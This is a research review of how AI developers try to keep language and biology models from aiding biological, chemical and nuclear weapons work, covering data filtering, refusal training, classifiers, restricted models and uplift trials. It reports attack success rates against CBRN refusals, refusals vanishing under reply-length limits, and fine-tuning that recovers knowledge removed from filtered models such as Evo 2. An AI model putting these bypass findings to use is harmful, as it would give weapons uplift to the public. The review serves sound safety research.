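Filtering the training data is still useful when a model can search the web, because other safeguards can fail. A developer already needs to stop such a model from misusing what it finds online, either by training it not to or by screening its answers. If that safeguard always worked, it should also stop the model from misusing what it remembers, and filtering would add nothing. When it fails, filtering still protects against a user who gets past it without having found the right documents. Screening also does nothing once somebody has stolen the parameters and runs the model elsewhere, which is the case Wei gave as the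 attraction of filtering.

### What the reply asked for

O'Brien replied to Wei, speaking for himself and not for his employers. He welcomed the account but thought that people should see more evidence before they changed their minds about filtering in either direction. He listed what Wei had left unanswered:

- How far did the dangerous abilities fall, and how far did harmless knowledge in neighbouring subjects fall with them?
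- Was the filter a simple word list or a pipeline with several stages?
- If harmless knowledge suffered, did Anthropic try to restore it by training on additional safe data?
- Did it replace the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects?
- Did the tests resemble textbook exams, or did experts design tasks for agents?
- Did Anthropic actually run these experiments, or did it extrapolate from simpler ones?

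The fifth question seems the most important for both method and policy, because published experiments on filtering mostly used exams or text prediction. If Anthropic measured how well a model carried out long tasks set by experts, its negative result would give developers better evidence about real assistance than *Deep Ignorance* does. If it used multiple-choice questions and a word list, the result would be weak evidence about better filters.

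O'Brien agreed that a naive filter will struggle to remove only the dangerous material. But he pointed out that his team's fairly simple pipeline had done little damage to a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of college-level biology. It is unclear whether this would hold in a model the size of Claude. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research want to study how the effect of filtering changes with model size but have lacked the computing power. O'Brien said he would be delighted if Anthropic published such a study.

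### One model for the public, another for registered scientists

O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid much of the harm to science. He reasoned that detailed dual-use knowledge may benefit a fairly small number of scientists, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could therefore pretrain one model on filtered data, take it through midtraining, and then make two versions.

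The first version would go through ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. O'Brien guesses that it might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate. The second would train on the documents that the filter had removed, and any other sensitive material, before post-training. Only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

The plan relies on the fact that filtered models can learn the missing subject if someone trains them on enough text about it. This is a problem for a developer that releases its model's parameters but useful for one that wants to put the knowledge back. The *Deep Ignorance* models still trailed the unfiltered one after 10,000 training steps, so the restricted version would probably need more than that.

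Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a second version of a model would need its own training run, which the company considers prohibitively expensive at the largest scale. O'Brien's plan avoids the second pretraining run, so this objection only partly applies to it. But each version still needs its own post-training, which would be the larger part of the cost if other developers' budgets look like Reflection AI's.

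Removable modules, such as those in GRAM, might avoid most of this duplication. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

The restricted version would still contain the dangerous knowledge. An attacker could try to steal it or register under a false identity, so the developer would need strong security and probably classifiers too. Monitoring should be easier because there would be far fewer users. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a scientist, and a doctoral student at a small university might find it harder to qualify than a researcher at a famous one.

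### Did Anthropic filter the data for Claude Opus 4?

One participant in the online discussion of Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already tried this on a released model, filtering some CBRN material out of the training data for Claude Opus 4. According to the participant, the company hoped to keep the model below the capability level that requires stricter protections, but could not show that it had succeeded.

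Anthropic's own documents support the second half of the claim. In its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4, Anthropic says it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the company's CBRN threshold but could not clearly rule it out. It released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of its safety policy, as a precautionary and provisional step. Anthropic gives the same reason in *Activating ASL-3 protections* and adds that its policy lets it apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

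The system card says the training data went through "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. This wording is too general to show whether weapons information was removed, since the classification could have targeted that or spam. Anthropic uses nearly the same phrase on its page about the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Even if the claim is true, it would not show that the filter failed. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was above the threshold, which is different from finding that it was. To measure a filter's effect, the company would have to compare Opus 4 with a version trained on unfiltered data.

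The system card gives some evidence for the safeguard Anthropic chose. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of plain requests that broke Anthropic's usage policy. Some of the failures concerned biology, and when Anthropic reran the biology requests with the new protections on, those protections blocked every harmful response. This shows that screening can catch harmful responses that refusals miss. None of the requests attempted a jailbreak, so the test doesn't measure how well screening holds up against a skilled attacker.

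### What other developers disclose

OpenAI has been the most explicit about removing CBRN data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models, where the company wrote that it had reused the filters from GPT-4o. So OpenAI had also filtered the data for a model that it served through an interface, where it could have relied on refusals and screening alone. The statement doesn't specify how much text the filters removed or where they drew the line between dangerous and ordinary biology. A researcher told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright.

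The effect of the filters is hard to see from outside. When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as a determined attacker might, they had no unfiltered version to compare it with. Reflection AI has since tested the larger gpt-oss model and 12 other open models on practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. Every model scored between 48.3% and 61%. A score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert biologist, even though the experts answered only questions in their own fields.

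gpt-oss scored at least 48.3% despite the filters. This fits Wei's finding that narrow filtering has a small effect. Alternatively, OpenAI's filters may have targeted fewer facts than the test covers, and the model might have scored higher without them.

Amazon appears to rely on refusals and screening. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of protection for a model that Amazon serves to customers, which are refusal training, content filters and continuous monitoring. It doesn't list the removal of training data among them. The model answers about 82% of WMDP's biology questions and 71% of its chemistry questions correctly, so it still has much of this proxy knowledge, whatever Amazon did to the training data.

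The same evaluation shows why companies like safeguards they can change. An outside firm ran a study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite was below Amazon's overall CBRN threshold, but found that the model gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. Krishna and colleagues say that Amazon responded by extending its content filters and monitoring more of the relevant topics. If Amazon had depended on filtering the training data, it would have had to either pretrain a new model or release this one as it was.

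Reflection AI can't screen conversations with Beam once people download it, so it arguably has more reason than Amazon to filter its training data carefully. Its safety overview lists pretraining data filtering for harmful content, but the detailed description covers duplicates, personal information and sexual material. The company says that filters aimed at individual harms will come in future models. Someone who read only the overview could easily believe that Reflection AI had removed weapons information from Beam's training data.

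Beam does have refusal training. Reflection AI tested it on 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should decline and 144 harmless ones. Beam declined 64.6% of the high-risk requests, behind only Meta's Muse Glimmer at 77.1% and just ahead of gpt-oss at 61.3%. None of the other ten open models declined more than 35.9%. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless requests, slightly fewer than the other models.

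These rates describe the models as their developers released them, before anyone trained the refusals away. Three of the tested models also served as the jury that decided what counted as a refusal, which could have affected the results.

Reflection AI justifies releasing Beam by comparing it with other open models, an approach known as marginal risk. It rates Beam's effect on biological weapons as limited because comparable models are already available. It also ran a small trial that gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero.

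The trial had too few participants to rule out that a model helps a small minority a great deal. One Kimi user scored 56, while the average for that group was 6.6. Under the marginal approach, if every developer compares its model with those already released, each release can look harmless while the whole field becomes steadily more capable. The approach also gives a developer little reason to filter, since an attacker could download a different model.

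Moonshot has recently gone further than most developers, though with hacking rather than biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data while training Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

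The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the removed material came from midtraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. If Moonshot left the pretraining corpus alone, the model would have kept whatever it learned about security there, which could explain why the drop was modest. Moonshot says it aims not to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, so it too measures its model against what already exists.

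O'Brien has become more cautious about such announcements. Later in 2026 he wrote that he worries companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and that his own paper may have been too optimistic about it for open-weight models, since attackers can retrain them or paste documents into the prompt. He also regretted the paper's footnote arguing that a model with a search tool adds little to what a person could find alone, because agents that automate his experiments help him enormously even though he can program. He thinks developers who want to keep releasing capable open models should invest in safeguards that survive retraining, and that the obstacle is more a lack of science than of scale.

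### The same tools in a censor's hands

Some critics object to these methods regardless of the burden on developers. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the techniques are not inherently limited to dangerous information. A method that keeps a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also keep it from discussing a massacre or criticising a government. Whoever controls the training decides what to block, and making a safeguard harder to get around also helps censors.

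They compare three points at which someone could intervene:

| | Filtering pretraining data | Training after pretraining | Controls while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining pipeline | The model's parameters | The running system |
| Computing needed | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
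| Ease of changing it | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Their main evidence comes from China. Press reports describe Chinese companies filtering politically sensitive material out of training data and building lists of forbidden keywords. The country's internet regulator reportedly also requires models to refuse a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Some Western models have avoided sensitive subjects when users wrote in simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese text available for training was already censored.

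Ball and Hackemann reject a halt to this work, because models without safeguards could help criminals and terrorists. In their account, a libertarian might support a halt because adults can decide for themselves what to read, and might see jailbreaks as a useful way around a censored model. Others might say that the danger of censorship is exaggerated, since governments can already ban models outright and courts in liberal democracies protect free speech. Ball and Hackemann ask for more disclosure, at least to independent auditors, for standard tests of what models suppress, and for many competing models so that no single one controls what people can learn.

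Filtering's resistance to jailbreaks is a reason to worry more about its use for censorship than about refusals. If a model refuses to discuss a forbidden event, the user at least knows that someone is withholding information, and may find a wording that gets past the refusal. A model trained without text about the event will say that it doesn't know or will make something up, and no jailbreak will recover the information. Filtering also produces one model for everyone, so a company that filtered its data to satisfy the strictest government would impose that government's choices on users everywhere.

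The objection is much weaker against removing weapons information. Ball and Hackemann reserve the word misuse for uses that violate recognised human rights or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users, and keeping weapons instructions from the public fits neither description well. But the objection makes the vagueness of developers' documents more troubling. If a company says only that it used several filtering methods, outsiders cannot tell whether it removed instructions for weapons or something its government dislikes.

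Publishing the filter would address the worry about censorship, but a list of the removed documents would also show an attacker what to retrain a model on. Giving the list only to auditors, as Ball and Hackemann's proposal allows, would avoid most of that risk. This would protect against censorship only if the auditors were independent of the government that might want it.

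## Does the answer differ for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons?

Developers usually treat CBRN weapons as one category, but nearly all the experiments on removing knowledge use biology, or medicine as a substitute for it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology, Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity, and the token-filtering and DETER experiments used medicine. Chen and colleagues filtered for all four CBRN categories, but they took both their test and their sample of harmful documents from WMDP, which has no radiological or nuclear questions. Their results therefore can't show how well a filter works on nuclear text. The closest to a nuclear experiment is GRAM's, in which one module held ordinary nuclear physics.

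Removing knowledge from a model should help most where people are stopped by a lack of knowledge, where ordinary science can do without the removed text, and where that text is hard to find again. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons differ on all three, so the biology results may not carry over to the other two.

### How much of the barrier is information?

The obvious obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is material. Fissile material takes a large industrial effort to produce, and governments guard existing stocks, so complete instructions would not be enough to build a weapon. For chemical weapons, Li and colleagues describe five stages, from buying the source materials to using the weapon. They point out that an attacker couldn't rely on the large chemical suppliers and would find much of the work harder outside a regulated laboratory. Biological weapons need less material, because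 pathogens reproduce, but making them takes skill with living cells.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write attack plans, on paper only, for fictional scenarios. One group had a search engine, another had an unreleased frontier model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with a model's help.

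The team counted a gain as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. In the table, the chance of success is the lowest of the experts' average estimates.

| Domain | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance that the plan succeeds | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
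| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

Experts often rated the model's chemistry teaching as good as a specialist's, yet the chemical weapons plans made with its help were technically no better than those of people using a search engine. Either the information was already easy to find, or the plans were limited by something other than information. In both cases, removing the chemistry knowledge from the model would probably have changed little.

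The table doesn't rank the four domains by danger. The nuclear scenario covered acquiring and moving material but not building a weapon, so it can't show whether a model helps with weapon design. Its planners also had an imaginary budget of $75,000, ten times that of the others, and needed no science background, while planners in the other three domains had each taken at least one relevant college course. Nobody carried out the plans, so the success rates are experts' guesses.

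Gupta and colleagues don't explain why the radiological domain stood out. Krishna and colleagues reported the same pattern for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, but Nemesys Insights ran that study too. The participant counts differ, but it may be the same study, so it isn't clearly independent confirmation. Amazon responded by adding training data aimed at the kinds of help the study had found and by updating its content filter. When the team repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues don't mention removing any knowledge, which suggests that a company serving its own model can sometimes fix such a problem without doing so.

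### The laboratory trial of novices

Biology is the one domain where researchers have run a large trial of hands-on work. In the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a modified virus. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Of the people with mid-2025 models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

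Models did help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Assembling DNA went worse, partly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. By the end, people who had used models found them less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without them had become more convinced that a model would have helped.

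The trial suggests that filtering these models would have made little difference to novices in the lab, because even with the safety classifiers off, the models didn't help noticeably more people finish than a search engine did. Written instructions are a poor way to learn how to keep cells free of contamination, which may be why both groups rated YouTube so highly.

The two percentages make that argument look stronger than it is. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It compared a model plus the internet with the internet alone, so it can't show what would happen if the text were hard to find anywhere. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and all its participants were new to this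 kind of laboratory work. Someone with a few years of training already has the manual skill and might gain much more from a model's knowledge.

The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. It ended in August 2025, and most of the models in it, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now more than a year old. Some of the problems were mistakes by the models, which later models may not make, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make far fewer errors with sequences and protocols. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. In Zhang and colleagues' computer-only study, models made novices about four times as accurate.

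If later models give instructions that a beginner can trust, withholding knowledge from those models could matter more than it did in 2025. But manual skill could remain the bottleneck however good the instructions get. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### Overlap with ordinary science, and what is already public

In biology and chemistry, dangerous knowledge overlaps with what students and drug companies use every day. That is why an overly aggressive filter damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, and why RMU damaged knowledge of virology. Li and colleagues used their chemistry questions to measure knowledge but left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments, because they were less certain that the benefit of erasing it would outweigh the harm to the model's general ability.

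Much of the biology is also public. Li and colleagues describe parts of WMDP as mostly covering knowledge that a low-skilled person could find through routine online sources. They still had two additional experts check every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and they assessed the benchmark against United States export controls with help from outside lawyers.

Nuclear weapons are different because governments have kept the most important details secret since the 1940s. A model trained on the web would mostly have read outside accounts of the weapons and the general science behind them. That science still overlaps with civilian work, since the physics that runs a reactor also underlies a weapon. Most of what a filter would find in a public corpus is probably harmless, such as text about power stations, medical isotopes, history and arms control.

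The secret part should therefore be the hardest knowledge to put back into a model, because an attacker can't download a training set for it. Because it is secret, a web corpus also contains little of it for a filter to remove, apart from declassified documents and leaks. A capable model could still work out some of the missing detail from open physics, and a filter could prevent that only by removing a lot of ordinary science. There seems to be no public experiment on this.

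### What tests exist

| | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test of weapons-related knowledge | WMDP, plus tests of laboratory troubleshooting | WMDP | None known | None known |
| Removal experiments with a measured result | Many | Few | None known | One, on general nuclear physics |
| Studies of human novices | Laboratory trial and planning studies | Planning study | Planning study | Planning study that left out building a weapon |

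Public tests of nuclear knowledge exist, but none of the three described here would show whether a model's weapons knowledge had been removed. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 questions written by experts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and even the best models of the time did poorly on them. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, extends this to about 1,240 questions on nuclear engineering. Models generally did well on facts and worse on calculation and concepts. A developer could use these engineering questions to check that a filter had left knowledge of reactor physics intact. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and proliferation to test what a model would advise a government to do.

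Krishna and colleagues tested Nova 2.0 Lite on public benchmarks that covered biology and chemistry, and the radiological problem appeared only in the study with human participants. A developer who relied on public benchmarks alone would have missed the one domain in which Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift.

### A nuclear classifier built with the government

The people best placed to test what a language model knows about nuclear weapons work for governments and can't publish most of what they know, so Anthropic took its models to them. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, had been testing Claude models since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

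After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used it to build a classifier for conversations, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the launch in August 2025.

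The NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic wouldn't show the NNSA its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated prompts to test the classifier. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

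Those figures are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, leaving about 80 of the 300 harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3% or 4%. Real conversations about nuclear subjects are almost all harmless, so even a 1% rate could produce more false alarms than real detections. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, classified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

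Anthropic runs the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic to monitor how the model is used, which doesn't change what the model knows. It offered to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The same indicators might help a developer filter training documents, but Anthropic doesn't report trying this. Anthropic also says that US and UK government testers found weaknesses in its other classifiers before and after deployment, and that it used the findings to strengthen them. Classifiers like these don't protect an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

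### Models that read sequences instead of words

Some biological models are trained on DNA or protein sequences and don't hold conversations. A user enters a sequence, and the model continues it or scores how plausible it is. Users don't make requests in words, so developers can't use examples of refusals to train the model to refuse. Developers also tend to release these models openly, which prevents them from monitoring use. Removing knowledge is therefore the main safeguard they can build in.

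Two well-known biology models were trained without some viral data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this exclusion made ESM3-open much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely affected its predictions for other proteins. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the Evo series among only a handful of biological design tools with any such safeguard.

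Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well Evo 2's exclusion holds. They fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen. Fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria didn't help as much, so extra training alone didn't explain the improvement. The model could also weakly identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity, although it had not trained on that virus. It scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion.

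*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* gives a partial answer by comparing Evo 2 with a protein model whose developers hadn't excluded viruses from its training data. When the models predicted the effects of mutations, Evo 2's average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one GPU, which closed much of the gap with the unfiltered model. Even without fine-tuning, a simple predictor trained on Evo 2's internal activity did about as well as the unfiltered model. The exclusion had evidently left some relevant information in place.

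How far the effects of fine-tuning spread depends on how closely the viruses are related. In the same experiments, Evo 2 was trained on some species in a genus (a group of related species) and quickly learned to predict another species in that genus that it hadn't seen. When the team held out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, the model gained about 20% in one case and showed no significant gain in the other.

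Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison in October 2026 with their protein models, whose filter cost less than $80 to undo. One family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the decline in the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences. For several other families, filtering made almost no measurable difference to predictions about mutations. The unfiltered models were best at predicting the family with the largest decline, so filtering may look ineffective on the others mainly because the models had little ability to predict them in the first place.

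In protein models with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many training entries made the damage to viral predictions only 1.6 times as large. Performance on other proteins stayed almost the same under the broadest filter, so developers of protein models can filter widely. In ordinary language models, by contrast, a broad biology filter risks weakening performance on neighbouring subjects.

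These tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not whether it could help someone cause harm, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects the two. They also left out the cost of finding suitable data, which is reasonable because most of it is public. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It adds that fine-tuning a filtered model has historically taken time and skill, a barrier that coding agents could lower.

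Maiwald and colleagues think controlling the data is more promising. When they removed only some viral families, the models did worse mainly on those families and couldn't compensate using data from the others, so restricting access to the sequences of a few dangerous families might work. But the restrictions would have to apply to sequences that laboratories haven't published yet, because the public repository used in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* already holds more than 10 million distinct sequences from viruses found in humans.

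## Do weapons categories belong in refusal datasets?

Maini and colleagues left biological, chemical and nuclear weapons off RefuseWeb's list of example categories without saying why. A developer could have good reasons to do the same, because a realistic request about a weapon may not be safe for everyone to read, even though the refusal is.

### Reasons to leave them out

Suppose the developer working for the magicians' guild writes this request for the model to decline: "What angle should the silvered pane stand at when the lamp shutter closes?" The refusal gives nothing away, but anyone who reads the request learns that the Vanishing Lantern uses a pane and a shutter and that the angle matters. One such request reveals little, but several hundred, written by people who know the trick, would show a beginner which questions to ask.

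Refusal datasets are also often public. For example, anyone can download RefuseWeb. Researchers who write weapons requests for tests treat them as sensitive. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), which tested ten models, withholds its full set of requests to prevent misuse. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, prints none of its harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the text their filter removed, though they worked only with proxy knowledge.

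Including a weapons category in the refusal data can also give a developer false confidence that the subject has been dealt with. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, the median attack success rate on CBRN requests was 33.8% for plain requests and 86.0% under the most effective attack. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) tested whether refusals on biology survive small changes to the framing, format or length of an exchange. Refusal rates for two of Google's Gemma models fell to 0% when the test limited the length of their replies. This was preliminary work from a weekend hackathon, but it suggests that a small change can be enough to remove a refusal. The risk of false confidence is a reason to test refusals under attack, but leaving the category out wouldn't make the model any safer.

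### What false documents did to filtered models

Developers who filter the training corpus have one more reason to hesitate before adding weapons examples to a refusal dataset. Any text about a subject may teach a model part of it, whatever the text is for, so these examples could partly undo the filtering. The closest evidence is an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues that went wrong.

The team reasoned that if removing hazardous biology makes a model harder to retrain, teaching it false biology should make it harder still. Anthropic had already reported success with this idea. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in the WMDP forget set as "weak" and "strong" versions. In the weak version, Claude introduced errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. In the strong version, it changed the papers radically and constantly referred to high-school cell biology. The team mixed these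 documents into midtraining.

The false documents did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. They seemed to slow relearning slightly when the team retrained the models and tested them with multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, they were more likely to raise the models' scores for proxy knowledge than to lower them.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. Biology-like text may have made the models familiar enough with the field's concepts to exploit shortcuts in the tests, without teaching them any correct facts. And because Claude rewrote the papers one at a time, the errors probably didn't form a consistent set of false beliefs. The first explanation doesn't fit the results well. A model that had learned shortcuts should score higher on multiple-choice questions, yet those were the only questions on which the false documents seemed to help.

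The team also tried a version for harmful requests in general, using the small chat models released by Maini and colleagues. Claude rewrote harmful answers so that the assistant complied but gave useless information, and the team trained the models on the rewritten answers. This training did not make the models more resistant to attack either.

Only part of this applies to refusal dialogues. The false documents were rewritten scientific papers, full of the subject's vocabulary. A dialogue in which an assistant declines to help with a biological weapon contains almost none of it. If that vocabulary caused the higher scores, a general request should do little harm, but a detailed one, written as a virologist would write it, is closer to the false documents.

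In post-training, developers commonly train the model to predict only the assistant's reply, so it reads the request without learning to write it, whereas in pretraining it learns to predict the request too. Reading alone is not completely harmless, since loss masking was easier to undo than token removal in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Still, the false-document experiment gives developers little reason to avoid general weapons requests in post-training, and a better reason to keep detailed ones out of a filtered model's pretraining corpus.

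### Reasons to include them

Without weapons examples, a model's behaviour on the subject depends on whatever spills over from other training. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe how that spillover works. When a model trains on refusing a harmful prompt x, the chance that it refuses another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to how similar the model finds the two:

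change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large when training on one prompt would move the model's parameters in much the same direction as training on the other. Harmful prompts tend to be similar in this sense, so training on a small number of refusals can make a model respond safely to many other harmful prompts. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples and the model responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

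A model trained to refuse to help with threats and scams will probably also refuse someone who says they want to poison a city. But it may answer a dangerous question phrased in technical language, because the question resembles the ordinary science questions it has learned to answer. Users with some scientific training are more likely to ask that kind of question, so a developer who leaves weapons out of the refusal dataset may get refusals mainly where they matter least.

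Current models disagree about which requests to refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with designing proteins. The requests came in 47 groups of three, and within each group only the target changed. The first target was an ordinary human protein, the second was a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third was a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The share of requests flatly refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. Three models failed to refuse even a separate set of requests that every model should decline.

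Some of the models also responded inconsistently to the same requests. When Weidener and colleagues changed the general instructions that came before 36 of the requests, the results moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models they tried, and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the other three. A scientist building an automated pipeline can't plan around that, because a refusal at one step stops everything after it. But an attacker can take each question to whichever model answers it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) calls this "safeguard arbitrage" and proposes a shared minimum standard to prevent it.

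Weapons examples in refusal datasets matter even for models trained on filtered data, because filtering alone won't stop a model from explaining a hazardous document that a user pastes in. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can't remove a model's willingness to help, and a developer who wants the model to refuse has to train it to do so.

Marshall and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sort biology into three tiers. The top tier is a tiny set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and they recommend both excluding these topics from training data and refusing requests about them from general users. The middle tier is dual-use research, which they would open to verified scientists through a restricted model. The bottom tier covers ordinary biology and general questions about risky subjects, which they say a model should never refuse.

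Together, these arguments favour including weapons categories. The risks come mostly from detailed requests, which a developer can leave out of a public dataset.

### What published datasets contain

Several widely used collections of harmful requests already cover weapons, but they are mainly tests, and training a model on them would spoil them for that purpose. HarmBench, a general collection, has a category that covers drugs as well as chemical and biological weapons, according to *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a survey of refusals in training data. The original release of AdvBench has no categories, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used a language model to sort its requests into six themes, one of which is weapons.

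*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also draws on FORTRESS, which has separate sets of requests for biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear weapons. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a related benchmark adapted to a Korean setting, pairs each adversarial request with a harmless one that uses similar keywords. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, has weapons requests for each domain.

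| Dataset | Weapons requests | What the requests are like |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 56 of 400, chemical and biological, including drugs | Some plain, some with supporting context |
| AdvBench | One of six themes, added afterwards | Harmful instructions |
| FORTRESS | Separate biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear sets | Adversarial, with harmless counterparts |
| *SomaliBench Eval* | 15 of 100, covering CBRN as a whole | Taken from HarmBench and AdvBench, in English and Somali |
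| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 36 for each of three CBRN domains, in each of two sets | Clearly harmful, in the judgement of four commercial models |
| BioTIER | 398 to refuse and 144 to answer, biology only | From vague to highly detailed |

Biology gets the most careful treatment and nuclear weapons the least. HarmBench has no nuclear category, and BioTIER covers only biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's requests by hand, and each request had to pass three rounds of expert review. Reflection AI presumably used BioTIER to test its Beam model on biology, since its test had the same numbers of requests as BioTIER.

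Marshall and colleagues share their requests with AI developers for testing models before release, and publish a running record of how often models refuse. This seems a sensible compromise, since outsiders can compare models without getting a list of expert questions. Li and colleagues similarly published the WMDP exam but asked people to register before they could download the hazardous papers behind it.

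We no longer learn much about the best models from obvious requests. FAR.AI asked four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge whether its requests were harmful, and every model either labelled each of the 216 CBRN requests harmful or blocked it. Models recognise danger less reliably when it is less obvious. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents 107 biology tasks, some routine and some written to conceal a biosecurity hazard without the usual warning words. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed threats. Models generally refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed threats.

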